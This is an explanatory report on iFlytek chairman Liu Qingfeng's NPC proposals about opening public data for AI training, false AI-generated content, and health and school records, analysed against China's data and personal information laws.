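# Liu Qingfeng's proposals to China's National People's Congress on data security, data sharing and personal information

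## Liu Qingfeng's role and China's data laws of 2021

Liu Qingfeng is the founder and chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese company that builds speech and language AI, and a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature. At the NPC's yearly sessions he has made proposals on AI policy, including several on which records AI developers may use and how they should protect those records. In 2024 he asked the state to open more data for training AI. According to iFlytek's *2025年年度报告* (2026), the company's annual report for 2025, he holds a doctorate in signal and information processing from the University of Science and Technology of China and has sat in every congress from the 10th, which opened in 2003, to the current 14th. Public institutions make up much of iFlytek's market. More than 77,000 local clinics and other primary-care providers use its diagnostic assistant,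 more than 3,000 schools use its homework-marking machines, and hospitals, courts, prosecutors and city governments also buy its software. Liu also chairs the group's medical company and owns about 5 per cent of iFlytek.

### What a deputy can do

The NPC meets once a year, normally in March, for about ten days. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, a guide from a website that follows the legislature, 2,977 deputies began the current five-year term, and the full congress has never voted down an item on its agenda. The NPC Standing Committee, which has about 170 members and meets through the rest of the year, does most of the lawmaking and passed both data laws discussed here. Liu's company biography does not mention a seat on the committee.

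Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Deputies* (2025), a deputy can debate and vote at the session, join other deputies in submitting a bill, and submit suggestions alone. A bill (*yi'an*) is a request for the legislature itself to act, usually by making or amending a law, and needs the backing of a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies. The presidium, which runs the session, almost never puts such a bill on the agenda, and a specialised committee reviews it instead. A suggestion (*jianyi*) can go to many kinds of public body, most often an agency under the State Council, China's cabinet. English-language press reports tend to call both "proposals". Most of Liu's are suggestions. He brought eight to the 2022 session, according to China Daily's *Suggestions and proposals from tech entrepreneurs* (2022).

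Deputies submit far more suggestions than bills. Changhao (2025), in *May 2025*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, counted 269 bills at the March 2025 session. Kong (2026), a deputy director of the NPC office that manages suggestions, reports in *How are deputies’ suggestions handled?* that deputies submitted 9,160 suggestions at the same session, about three per deputy, and that officials distributed them among 211 bodies. The receiving body must reply within three months of the referral date, or within six months if the suggestion is broad or difficult to handle. Officials referred the 2025 suggestions on 26 March, so replies were due by late June or late September. A side-by-side text by Wei (2025), in *Law on the Delegates to the National People’s Congress*, shows the same limits in the August 2015 version of the law, so they also applied to the suggestions Liu made between then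 and the 2025 amendment.

A suggestion is not good evidence that its sponsor influenced a law. Every suggestion gets an answer, and China Daily's *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (2025) reported that the responsible bodies had dealt with all 9,160 on schedule. In its reply, an agency can promise action, decline to act, or describe work it had already begun.

Agencies can also influence what deputies propose. Changhao describes a system that the Standing Committee has been building since 2020, in which government agencies brief deputies on their current priorities and recommend topics before the deputies submit anything. When one of Liu's suggestions resembles a policy that follows a year later, he may have helped to bring the policy about, or he may have known that it was coming. Changhao suspects that this vetting affects bills more than suggestions, because single-signature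 documents are harder to monitor, so its effect on any particular suggestion of Liu's is a guess. Better evidence of Liu's influence would be an agency's written reply that accepts a specific request, or a drafting record that mentions it. Agencies post some of their replies online.

Chinese deputies keep their ordinary jobs, so Liu can ask for wider access to medical or school records as a legislator while he runs a company that would gain from it. Article 59 of the law on deputies forbids deputies to use their position to intervene in bidding or, under wording added in 2025, to "engage in disguised commercial activities for personal gain". It does not mention suggestions about a deputy's own industry.

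### Data security, public data and personal information

Three terms recur in Liu's proposals and are easily confused. Article 3 of the Data Security Law defines "data security" as data being effectively protected and lawfully used, with its holder able to keep it that way. The definition covers unlawful use as well as leaks and hacking, so a hospital that encrypts its records flawlessly but uses them unlawfully does not meet it.

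Article 4 of the Personal Information Protection Law defines "personal information" as any recorded information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Neither that law nor the Data Security Law defines "public data". In Chinese policy debates, and in this report, the term means data that government bodies and public service providers collect or produce in their work. The Data Security Law uses a narrower term, "government data".

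If a county's public hospital treats a 13-year-old for asthma, its record of the treatment is personal information because it identifies the child. The record is also public data in the policy sense, because a public service provider produced it in the course of its work. Data security concerns how the hospital must keep and use the record. If the hospital replaces the child's name with a code and locks the key in another office, the record is still personal information, since somebody with the key can identify the child. If the hospital instead publishes only the number of asthma admissions in the county each year, and nobody can trace that figure to a patient, the figure is not personal information. The Data Security Law still covers it, because that law applies to any record of information, in electronic or other form.

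### The Data Security Law

The Standing Committee adopted the Data Security Law on 10 June 2021, and it took effect on 1 September. Article 13 sets out the law's general approach, which commits the state to pursue development and security together. Under the English text of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the state is to promote security through data use and industrial growth, and to ensure that security in turn supports both. Advocates of opening data and of guarding it can both cite this article, and it does not specify which aim takes priority when they conflict.

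Article 21 requires the state to classify data and grade it by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm that would follow if somebody altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used it. The harm may be to national security, the public interest, or the rights of individuals and organisations. The article names two grades. "Important data" is what regions and government departments list in their catalogues. "Core data" concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests, and is more strictly controlled.

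A data handler's duties depend on the grade of the data. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), a full translation of the law from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, every handler must run a security management system (Article 27). A handler of important data must also name a person responsible for security and send the authorities regular risk assessments (Articles 27 and 30). Whether a hospital's patient files count as important data depends on the catalogue for the region or the health sector, not on Article 21 alone.

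The Data Security Law's provisions on open government data are modest. Article 41 requires state bodies to disclose government data promptly and accurately, "according to provisions", except where the law forbids disclosure. Article 38 requires the same bodies to keep personal information and trade secrets confidential, so Article 41 does not give anyone access to patient files. Article 42 commits the state to draw up catalogues of open government data, build a unified platform for it and promote its use, but sets no deadline or quality standard. Neither Article 41 nor Article 42 mentions AI.

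These duties also apply only to state bodies and, under Article 43, to organisations that laws or regulations authorise to manage public affairs. Those organisations are covered only for data they handle in performing their statutory duties. A disease-control centre fits that description more easily than a hospital treating a child for asthma. The chapter also does not cover authorised operation, in which a government licenses operators to process public data and offer products made from it. A proposal to give AI developers hospital or school data thus goes well beyond what Articles 41 and 42 require.

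### The Personal Information Protection Law

Article 53 of the Data Security Law confirms that data about identifiable people is also subject to separate rules on personal information. The Standing Committee adopted the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November.

Anyone who handles personal information needs a legal ground from Article 13. The list in the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) has seven entries:

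1. the person's consent;
2. necessity for a contract with the person, or for managing staff under lawful labour rules;
3. necessity for a statutory duty;
4. a public health emergency, or an emergency that threatens life, health or property;
5. reasonable use for news reporting and similar work in the public interest;
6. reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public;
7. other circumstances that laws or administrative regulations provide for.

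The list does not include AI model training or scientific research. A company that wants to train a model on patient records will usually need the patients' consent, unless the legislature or the State Council creates a new ground under the seventh entry.

Consent is also narrow. Article 14 requires new consent when the purpose changes, so a patient who agreed to treatment has not agreed to the training of a commercial model. Under Article 23, a hospital that passes records to another organisation for its own use must tell patients who will receive them and why, and must obtain "separate consent" to that specific step. The rules are looser for suppliers that work on the hospital's behalf. Article 21 allows the hospital to entrust processing to a supplier under an agreement that fixes the purpose, period and method, and the supplier may not go beyond it. A firm such as iFlytek could therefore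 run a diagnostic tool on a hospital's records under Article 21 without gaining the right to reuse those records for its own products.

Articles 28 to 31 add protection for sensitive personal information, meaning information that could easily injure a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property if leaked or used illegally. The examples in Article 28 include health records, biometric data, financial accounts and all personal information about children under 14. The widely used translation by Creemers and Webster (*Translation*, 2021) has "grave harm" to safety or property, but the Chinese text has no word for "grave", so the legal threshold is lower than the English implies.

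A handler may use sensitive information only for a specific purpose, with sufficient need and under strict protection. Article 29 requires separate consent, and under Article 30 the handler must explain why the use is necessary and how it affects the person. The last paragraph of Article 13 removes the need for consent when any of that article's second to seventh legal grounds applies, so the consent rule in Article 29 appears to matter mainly when consent is the legal ground.

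For a child under 14, Article 31 requires the consent of a parent or guardian and dedicated rules for handling the child's information. The asthma record is therefore sensitive because of both its content and the patient's age. The age limit has an odd effect in junior secondary classes that include pupils of 13 and 14, since the same homework scores are automatically sensitive for the younger pupils but not for the older ones.

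Anonymised data is exempt from all these rules, but Article 73's definition is hard to meet. The personal information must be processed so that it can no longer identify anyone and nobody can reverse the processing. De-identified data cannot identify anyone without additional information, such as the key to the codes in the hospital example. The law treats de-identification as a security measure (Article 51), and de-identified records remain fully subject to its rules. Developers who promise to "remove names" are normally describing de-identification. Speech data is particularly hard to anonymise because a voice can identify the speaker even after every name is removed.

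The penalties also differ in scale. The highest fixed fine in the Data Security Law is 10 million yuan, for breaching the rules on core data. Article 47 also allows fines of up to ten times unlawful gains for data-trading intermediaries that fail to check where the data came from and who is trading it. Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual revenue for grave violations. Five per cent of iFlytek's 2025 revenue of 27.1 billion yuan would be about 1.36 billion yuan.

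### Before and after 2021

The NPC session of March 2021 took place three months before the Data Security Law was adopted and five months before the Personal Information Protection Law was. Both texts were well advanced by then. NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, a legislative history, dates the official explanation of the first draft to 28 June 2020 and places the law on the Standing Committee's yearly plans from 2019. Creemers, Shi and Dudley (2020), in *Translation*, published an English version of a draft of the Personal Information Protection Law in October 2020. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* traces the idea for that law to the five-year plan of the 11th Standing Committee, whose term began in 2008. The Standing Committee's legal staff drafted the Data Security Law and shared the drafting of the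 Personal Information Protection Law with the Communist Party's cyberspace office. Liu could have commented on these drafts in a suggestion in March 2021, but that suggestion could not have prompted either law. His proposals from 2022 onwards are the ones to compare with the enacted texts.

The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, set out in more detail how both laws apply to data that organisations handle over networks. Article 19 requires providers of generative AI services to strengthen the security management of their training data, meaning the text, images, speech or records from which a model learns.

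The Standing Committee then amended the older Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The National People's Congress said on its website that the purpose was to support research and reduce the risks of AI. The amendment commits the state to developing training data resources and computing power, and to strengthening the monitoring of AI risks. It does not add to the seven legal grounds for processing personal information in Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law, so a developer who wants identifiable patient or pupil records still needs to rely on one of those seven.

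## Opening public data for AI training and keeping it reliable

Liu asked for a national data platform at the NPC session of March 2023, about three months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wanted China to speed up work on its own large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to write from large collections of text. He said Chinese institutions had released several, but a clear gap with ChatGPT remained. The data request takes up one sentence in *加速构建创新生态 深化人工智能融合应用* (董 and 刘, 2023), a China Securities Journal page of interviews with deputies. Liu called there for more investment in public computing power and for a "national data resource platform" to supply developers of Chinese-language models. He did not specify there which data the platform would hold, who could use it or how its operator would protect it. *NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward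 China's large language models* (Ma, 2023), a summary of Liu's proposals for English readers, does not mention the platform. iFlytek released a language model, Spark, two months after the session.

In March 2024 Liu asked for a national development plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, to build on the AI plan China published in 2017. The new plan would cover computing power, high-quality data sharing, evaluation standards, research, training of specialists, law and ethics (Ma, 2024, *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country*).

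China Trade News (2024) printed a much fuller version of the data item. Liu wanted a national platform that would pool public data, high-quality e-books, high-quality audio and video, data from industry, and open-source data from the internet. National laboratories, national key laboratories, national AI open innovation platforms and leading companies would get priority access at low cost through competitions in which the state posts a research task and bidders apply to lead it. The text does not name an agency to run the platform or oblige any public body to contribute.

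Liu called this "opening and sharing", but open data usually means data that anyone can download, and the item sets no terms for anyone outside the four favoured groups. iFlytek fits three of those groups. It is a leading company in its field, and iFLYTEK's *ESG Report 2024* (2025) lists a national key laboratory for cognitive intelligence and a national AI open innovation platform among the company's milestones.

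The only safeguard in the item is a request that government and industry settle intellectual property questions "reasonably". The item does not mention personal information, anonymisation or the Data Security Law's data grades. Elsewhere in the proposals, Liu asked for faster work on AI laws and for research on AI ethics, but he did not connect either to the platform.

### The case for a state platform

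The press reports do not give Liu's reasoning in full, but his requests imply the following argument. AI models need good data, but China's supply is scattered, and public bodies hold a valuable part of it. Companies cannot gather it alone, so the state should pool it and open it.

*人工智能就绪的公共语料库* (郑 and 杨, 2026), a Fudan University study of public text collections for AI, cites a forecast that high-quality public text on the web will run out in about 2028. Even a large stock of data may be unsuitable, because training data often suits only one technical method, as 林 (2025) notes in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*. When some Chinese self-driving companies switched to "end-to-end" models, which learn the whole driving task at once, they could use only about 2 per cent of their old road-test data. A national platform would face the same problem each time methods changed, so it would need a permanent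 budget for relabelling as well as an initial collection effort.

林 also describes China's training data as low-quality, scarce and widely scattered. Public institutions hold medical records, exam questions, court documents, company registrations and historical material from libraries. This data is relatively accurate, but local governments develop it separately, setting their own prices and interpreting the rules in their own way. 林 compares the result to a motorway with many independently run toll stations.

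Much of what Liu listed does not belong to the state, however, because e-books, films and recordings usually have private rights holders. Under China's Copyright Law, as 林 explains, a developer must get permission before using a protected work, and the law's 13 exceptions do not clearly cover AI training. This can make companies cautious. After CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic papers, accused the AI search company Metaso of using its material without permission, Metaso stopped indexing CNKI, although it argued that it had used only bibliographic entries and abstracts, which it considered fair use. A state platform could not offer recent books unless the government bought licences or the legislature changed the law. It is unclear from Liu's word "reasonably" which of these he favours.

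The evidence is mixed on whether companies can gather the data alone. 郑 and 杨 agree with Liu that they cannot, because a public collection is slow and expensive to build and draws most of its material from public bodies. In *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放*, 王, 何 and 郑 (2026) report that companies in a large eastern city said their own data fell far short of their needs, and that model developers kept collecting and cleaning the same kinds of material in parallel. But 林 finds that companies will produce and trade good data, even where its legality is unclear, if the technical direction is settled and the profits look attractive, and partly blames the shortage on investors who want quick returns. Liu's claim is therefore strongest for records that only public bodies hold, and weaker for web text or industrial data that companies could collect if it were profitable.

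That leaves the step from need to remedy. Liu's proposal assumes that public bodies will hand over usable data once a platform exists, and the case study by 王 and colleagues gives good reason to doubt it. They held 14 focus groups with agencies, public service providers and companies, and took part in the city's own work on AI data from March to August 2025. They sort the obstacles into four kinds:

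- **Agencies do not understand the task.** Many officials regard written records as a by-product that they keep for the file, and they mix up text collections, datasets and knowledge bases.
- **They do not want to do it.** Cleaning and labelling earn little credit. A hospital's IT department complained that the people who label do not understand the material, and that the people who understand it do not label.
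- **They cannot manage it.** Departments use the same word for different things, and few have automatic tools. One official described several days of work each time a policy changed.
- **They do not dare to share.** Nobody has defined which content is sensitive, who should remove identifying details, or who takes the blame after a leak.

王 and colleagues argue that each obstacle leads to the next, and that fear of blame then keeps agencies from gaining the experience they need to overcome their initial ignorance. They inferred this causal order from interviews in one city and did not test it elsewhere. The city is one of China's leaders in digital government, so agencies elsewhere are probably less ready to share data.

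A national platform would help most with the third obstacle, because it could supply common tools and standards, but it would do little about officials' fear of blame. Officials risk almost nothing by refusing to share data, since the Data Security Law's duty to publish government data has no deadline, but they may lose their careers if they share a file that turns out to be sensitive. 王 and colleagues recommend protection for officials who experiment within the law, rewards such as extra computing power for departments that contribute good data, and shared software for cleaning and de-identification. Liu's 2024 item includes none of these measures.

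### False content in the data supply

By March 2025 Liu was also worried about whether the data was true, and at that year's session he warned about "hallucination", the tendency of language models to produce false statements that read like fact. *The slippery slope*, Zhu's Shanghai news report on the session, quotes his proposal for a "safe, trustworthy, and dynamically updated information source and knowledge database", with labels showing how credible its contents were. Liu also asked regulators and technology platforms to set up systems for managing hallucinated data and to remove it regularly.

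He was concerned that false statements generated by AI models would end up in the data used to train later models. Suppose a model invents an episode in the life of a Tang dynasty poet and a user posts the text on a history site. A developer's software later copies the site into its training data, the next model learns the invention as fact, and more people repeat it. Zhu adds that newer reasoning models make the problem worse because their false statements are more logically consistent and so harder to spot.

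False content is a different problem from a leak. The invented episode exposes nobody's secrets, and encryption or access controls would not stop it. A stolen medical file, by contrast, may be accurate, and a model could learn sound medicine from it. Limiting who can see data addresses leaks, but dealing with false content requires a record of where each item came from and a way to correct it.

The two problems overlap when somebody corrupts data on purpose. The Data Security Law grades data partly by the harm that altering it would cause, so deliberate "poisoning" of a training set is an ordinary data security matter. 郑 and 杨 group both problems under "trustworthiness" and ask for integrity checks, traceable sources and the removal of personal details. They cite an audit in which more than 70 per cent of datasets lacked licence information. If developers often cannot tell who licensed a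 dataset, they will struggle to judge whether every claim in it is credible.

China IPR reports that Liu warned at a copyright conference in Hefei in August 2025 that AI hallucination could both produce false information and leak personal data. He also said that anyone may use AI-generated content but that it "must be strictly labeled".

Cleaner data would reduce hallucination but not end it. *环球时报研究院邀请多位专家聚焦讨论:人工智能幻觉,怎么破?* (马) quotes Shi Lin of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, who attributes hallucination to flaws in training design and model architecture as well as insufficient data. Shi explains that a model picks likely words one after another and does not correct itself after a wrong one. A model trained on true sentences could therefore still produce a false one. *Rapid development of AI leads to "information pollution"*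 (Guo, 2025) suggests adding more authentic news data, which would improve the training data without anyone having to find every falsehood already in it.

Someone would also have to assign the credibility labels, and Liu does not say who in his reported remarks. This hardly matters for a company registration number, which anyone can check against the register, but an official labeller could mark an unwelcome account of a disputed historical event as unreliable. The risk is real, because 郑 and 杨 expect a public collection to carry shared values as well as facts. A workable scheme would need published criteria and a way to appeal, and it could start with material that has a clear reference source.

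Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, took a more relaxed view of hallucination in the same month. He is a member of the national political advisory body that meets alongside the NPC, not a deputy. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports that he argued regulators should tolerate a moderate amount of hallucination and let companies correct general mistakes themselves. He feared that strict accuracy requirements would limit models' creativity and discourage companies from taking risks.

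The two men mostly address different stages. Zhou is concerned with penalties after a model makes a mistake, and Liu with the material models learn from. A regulator could spare a company a fine for one invented quotation and still require it to keep that quotation out of its next training set. The two approaches conflict over mistakes that spread before the company corrects them. Zhou's works best for a private answer that one user reads. It is weaker for text that users publish, because correcting the model does not remove the copies already in circulation.

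### What the state has done

The government adopted a policy close to Liu's first request within months. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. Article 6 promotes platforms for public training data, the shared use of computing power, and the orderly opening of public data by class and grade. Article 7 requires developers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another lawful ground for using personal information. Developers must also take effective steps to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

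Article 6 covers both the computing power and the data platform that Liu had requested four months earlier. The timing alone does not show that he influenced the measures, and neither 林 nor 王 and colleagues credit him with the policy. The state had already committed to public platforms for training data when he made his 2024 proposal, which added a list of contents and a list of priority users. Developers also already had a duty to improve the accuracy of training data when he raised the problem of false content in 2025, but the measures do not provide for credibility labels or a shared database of trusted sources.

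Rules for a different kind of label followed soon after the 2025 session. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), a law firm's bulletin for March and April, describes new rules and standards for labelling AI-generated content, as well as national standards for the security of training data. The internet regulator had published a draft of the labelling rules in September 2024, so Liu's remarks in March could not have prompted them. The labels also differ from what he requested, because they identify text as machine-generated without showing whether it is true.

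The National Data Administration, which coordinates data policy, runs the programme closest to Liu's platform. China had more than 100,000 "high-quality datasets" at the end of 2025, according to a count linked in 张 (2026), *国家数据局局长刘烈宏：将加快出台高质量数据集格式要求、质量评测、数据标注等国家标准*, but the count does not show how many of them an outside developer can obtain. In July 2026 the administration's head, Liu Liehong, promised national standards for the format, quality testing and labelling of such datasets. He rejected a single storage format for all agencies and companies as too expensive, and preferred shared descriptions that let machines interpret data held in different formats. That would ease the confusion over terms that 王 and colleagues found, and would cost less than rebuilding every database.

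The administration addressed the legal risks on 3 November 2026. 澎湃新闻's *国家发展改革委：针对人工智能用数所涉及的数据安全问题，探索新型治理机制* (2026) quotes Luan Jie, head of the administration's policy department, on plans for the years to 2030. The administration will speed up guidance on lawful data circulation and anonymisation, and "explore" a new way of governing data security when AI uses data. Luan said the new mechanism should strengthen protection and leave room for lawful innovation. The administration also promised rules on who is responsible for developing public data, and six lines of work on datasets, including expansion, labelling and quality.

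Guidance on anonymisation could advance Liu's aim more than another platform would. 林 reports that companies find the current requirement both too strict and too vague, and the officials in the case study did not know who should remove sensitive details or how. But Luan announced only an intention to explore such guidance, with no draft or date for one. Agency guidance also cannot change the Personal Information Protection Law's definition of anonymised data.

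### Who would gain from access

Companies told 王 and colleagues that most valuable public data reaches them through authorised operation, in which government-licensed operators provide the data. One company said that three to six months was fast for an approval and that some took most of a year or longer. The data loses value during the wait. The material the city planned to publish for everyone came from some 70 government websites, so most of it was probably public already.

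Delay and expense are harder on a small company, which has fewer staff to handle applications and less money to keep it going while it waits. 林 adds that separate local schemes shut out innovative companies that need nationwide data, and create opportunities for hidden corruption and local favouritism. Liu's national platform would remove some of the places where companies must apply and pay for data, but its priority rule would give established institutions, including his own company, an advantage.

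His other requests show a similar pattern. In 2025 he asked the government to encourage state-owned companies to prioritize AI models developed on Chinese chips. *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour* (Ma, 2025) also reports his statement that iFlytek's Spark was the only publicly downloadable language model not trained on chips from the American company Nvidia. By his own account, then, only iFlytek's model met the test at the time. This is a reason to examine closely who qualifies under any rule he proposes. It does not make his arguments wrong, and none of these sources shows that iFlytek received public data on special terms.

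There are serious arguments for giving some institutions priority. Few organisations can afford to train a large general model, so a startup might have little use for a national text collection even if it were free. A short list of users is also easier to supervise, and institutions would have to earn their access through competitions. Liu asked in the same 2024 proposals that Chinese models be open to developers. Small companies could then benefit from the data by building products on models that larger companies had trained.

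The best reply starts from the low cost of copying data. A startup can receive the same dataset as iFlytek the next day, so the state does not have to decide who goes first, as it does with hours on a public supercomputer. 林 therefore proposes a national platform that would license each dataset to several companies at once after a single review. Prices would fall as demand grew, and the agencies that contributed data would receive a share of the income. Small firms that want only part of a collection, such as court documents for a legal tool, could license selected regions or fields. 郑 and 杨 add that it would be unfair for the state to subsidise the needs of particular groups with taxpayers' money, because taxpayers have already paid for public data.

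Supervision is the better reason for a short list, because every extra copy of sensitive data could leak. But it justifies a security test open to any applicant, not a preference for institutions of a certain rank. 王 and colleagues suggest that developers train models inside a controlled facility so the raw data never leaves. Such facilities are expensive, and 林 warns that the technology is still slow and hard to deploy widely. If each company had to build its own, large firms would keep their lead even under equal licensing terms, so the public platform would have to provide the secure facility along with the data.

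## Personal information in health and school AI

Liu's health and school proposals depend on records about particular people. The Personal Information Protection Law protects these records much more strictly than the text and recordings he mostly seeks in his requests for open training data. Most details of the proposals come from press summaries, which may omit safeguards that were in the documents he submitted.

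### The epidemic warning system of 2021

In March 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Liu asked for a national AI system that would monitor patient case data for signs of contagion before an outbreak, according to China Daily's *Deputy calls for AI-powered system to bolster epidemic prevention capabilities*. Liu described a "multi-point trigger mechanism", in which signals from several kinds of places could set off an alert. Software would also search medical records for people who might be infected, and automated phone calls would screen suspected cases and follow up with confirmed patients.

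Clinics and hospitals would therefore pass patients' records to whoever ran the system, and the robots would add what people said on the phone. In the reported remarks, Liu did not say who would run the system or how long they could keep the records. In Xinhua's *China should build AI-enabled disease prevention, control system* (2021), he said AI had performed "beyond our expectations" in the pandemic and asked for more research funding. Neither article mentions him proposing any privacy safeguards.

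Two privacy statements from the same session appear alongside Liu Qingfeng's remarks but came from others. In the China Daily article, Liu Yan, a deputy and district official in Shanghai, called for stronger data protection and noted that data about Covid patients and their contacts had leaked online several times. China Trade News (2021), which quotes Liu Qingfeng on AI's growth as an industry, also reports a proposal from the China Association for Promoting Democracy, one of China's minor political parties, that AI companies be required to anonymise the information they collect before claiming any property right in it.

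The Personal Information Protection Law was still a draft at the time. The enacted text's legal basis for handling personal information in public health emergencies would not fit Liu's system well, because the system is meant to work before an emergency. Hospitals have a statutory duty to report diagnoses of listed infectious diseases, such as measles, to the health authorities. It is less clear that this duty covers using software to scan every feverish patient's file for suspected cases.

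An infectious-disease warning system in Hefei, where iFlytek has its headquarters, gives an idea of the scale. *传染病预警多点触发系统的设计与实现* (陈, 胡, 赵 and colleagues, 2024), by three authors from the city's health information centre and one from iFlytek, describes the system. It draws on data from 1,425 primary-care providers, 18 hospitals, more than 2,580 schools, 4,134 pharmacies and four laboratories, as well as drug purchases made through medical insurance. It monitors 55 diseases and has created 14.4 million disease files in a city of about ten million people. It had sent doctors 121,000 reminders to report a case, and the paper lists more than 54,000 new case reports. These figures do not show how many outbreaks the system caught early or how many healthy people it flagged. The project's only links to Liu's proposal are iFlytek's involvement and the design.

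### Pupils' mental health and hospital test results

Two of Liu's eight suggestions in 2022 involved moving personal records. 中国科大报 (2022), the newspaper of the University of Science and Technology of China, gives the fullest summary. Liu wanted the Ministry of Education and the National Health Commission to set up a mental health service and an AI screening platform for depression, and to screen every primary and secondary school pupil in the country. He also asked the medical insurance authorities to cover depression and counselling under outpatient benefits for chronic conditions.

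Pupils' answers would go to the platform, and the results presumably to schools, parents and clinics. The insurance request would add insurers as recipients, since they normally need to know the diagnosis before they pay for treatment. The summary does not mention parental consent, limits on who sees a result, or a right to refuse. *Educators call for more attention to the prevention and treatment of depression* (Global Times, 2022) and *IFLYTEK Chairman Proposes to Optimize Educational and Medical Services with AI* (Zhang, 2022) do not mention these either.

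There is a good case for screening everyone. Liu pointed out that adolescent depression often recurs and can be disabling, and a universal test singles nobody out. But it also creates health records about children who are well. Yu Minhong, founder of the education company New Oriental, made a separate proposal on the subject that year and, according to Global Times, cited a detection rate of 7.4 per cent for major depression among adolescents in 2020. At that rate, a school of 1,000 pupils would have 74 with major depression. Suppose a test identifies 90 per cent of them and clears 90 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 67 of the 74, along with about 93 of the other 926, so more than half of the flagged pupils would not have the condition. Their results would still be sensitive personal information, and a school that kept them would be storing a damaging and mistaken label. A safe scheme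 would need a clinician to check each positive result soon after the test, and a rule for deleting or correcting the wrong ones.

Liu also suggested that hospitals accept one another's test results. According to Zhang, he cited a survey in which 73 per cent of respondents had repeated an examination at a different hospital, and he recommended a shared platform for medical images, modelled on practice in Anhui province. The Chinese news site 环球网 reports that the health ministry had already issued its first notice on the subject in February 2006, and that new national rules took effect on 1 March 2022, days before Liu's session opened. Its article describes a patient who had two lung CT scans within a week because the second hospital would not rely on the first one's results. Progress was so slow that the government's annual work report raised mutual recognition in 2024, 18 years after the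 first notice, according to 姚, 杨 and 刘 in the health newspaper 健康报.

When one hospital shares a record with another to treat the same patient, the purpose hardly changes, and the patient is usually present and can agree on the spot. The risk is that the second hospital may be able to open more of the patient's records than it needs. The government website of Wujin, a district in Jiangsu province, describes a woman with back pain who transferred between two hospitals and went straight to surgery planning without a new scan. Her doctors could see her CT and MRI images from the past few years, and every public hospital and primary-care provider in the district can open such files "through authorisation". The website does not explain whether the patient or the platform gives that authorisation. A doctor who needs last week's spinal scan does not normally need every other scan the patient has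 had, and the law limits processing to the minimum required for the purpose. The platform could comply by opening only the relevant images and logging each access, but the summaries of Liu's suggestion include neither measure.

### One screening result, three uses

The school proposal becomes more legally difficult the further a pupil's test result is passed on. For example, a 13-year-old might complete a depression test at school on a platform run by an AI company.

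A school needs a legal ground for collecting personal information before a pupil answers the first question in a mental health screening. If that ground is consent, it must come from a parent. Some parents will refuse, so screening every pupil would need a different ground, most likely a statutory duty to screen. Liu asked the Ministry of Education for a special plan on adolescent mental health, but a ministry's plan is neither a law nor an administrative regulation, so it could not create a new legal ground by itself.

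The purpose at this point is to find out whether the pupil needs help and to arrange it. A counsellor and a clinic need the result for that, but a teacher choosing the football team does not. If the school relies on consent, it needs the parents' separate consent to send the result to a hospital when it refers the pupil there. Anonymising the result would not work, because the people treating the pupil must know who the pupil is. The law also requires an impact assessment before anyone processes sensitive information, and Article 24 lets the family reject a decision that has a major effect on the pupil if software alone made it.

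A county health authority may want to know how common depression is among its pupils. Each school can count its positive results and send only the total. In a large school, nobody can be identified from that total, so the authority receives no personal information. In a village school with eight pupils in a year group, neighbours may be able to guess who a single positive result belongs to. The authority would have to combine the figures from small schools or withhold them.

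The school still uses personal records to produce the count, so the original consent form should mention statistics. If it does not, the school needs new consent or another legal ground. Following the same pupils for several years is a bigger problem, because the authority would need one record per pupil, linked by a code, and coded records are still personal information. Depression is not infectious, so epidemic reporting duties do not apply, and the authority would need another statutory duty or new consent from the parents.

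The company also wants to use the results to train a model that it will sell to other schools. In the summaries of his 2022 suggestions, Liu does not ask for this use. The company holds the records only as the school's supplier, so it may not reuse them for its own products and must return or delete them when the contract ends.

To train the model on identifiable records, the company would normally need new parental consent that names the company and describes the commercial purpose. The school could not make screening conditional on this consent, since the test works without the training. If parents consent and later withdraw, Article 47 requires the company to delete the record. But processing done before the withdrawal remains valid under Article 15, and the law has no rule on whether the company must retrain a model already trained on the record.

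The company's other option is to anonymise the data. A large table of scores and broad age bands might count as anonymous, but recordings of pupils talking about their feelings almost certainly would not, because their voices and the details they mention can identify them.

### Entry rules for health AI in 2026

In March 2026, Liu proposed entry rules and supervision for AI in basic public health, the package of free services that local clinics provide, in an interview with China Securities Journal (2026). Products such as AI family doctors and health assistants would have to meet standards for data security and accuracy before clinics could use them, and evaluators would continue to monitor the products' performance afterwards. Rules for use would define the setting, the procedure and who is responsible, and would "strictly" apply privacy and data security requirements.

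This is the clearest request for privacy protection in the reports of his health and school proposals. A product that failed the standard could not enter the service, and later monitoring could catch one that deteriorated. But the interview does not describe what the standard contains, and it does not cover consent, retention, reuse for training or the body that would enforce the rules. Neither the interview nor the reports of his 2021 and 2022 proposals mention the Data Security Law or the Personal Information Protection Law.

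Liu described an assistant that would combine a person's habits, diet and family medical history to judge their health and give individual advice. That information would pass from residents to their clinic and to the company behind the assistant. Family history also includes information about relatives who never signed up. If a woman tells her assistant that her brother has Huntington's disease, the system holds sensitive information about both of them.

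In the same interview, Liu asked for a national programme on AI and rare diseases, in which AI companies, specialist hospitals and drug companies would work together to connect treatment with research. He did not attach the privacy requirements to this programme in the interview. It may need them most, because removing a patient's name from a file does little to hide their identity if only three people in a province have the condition.

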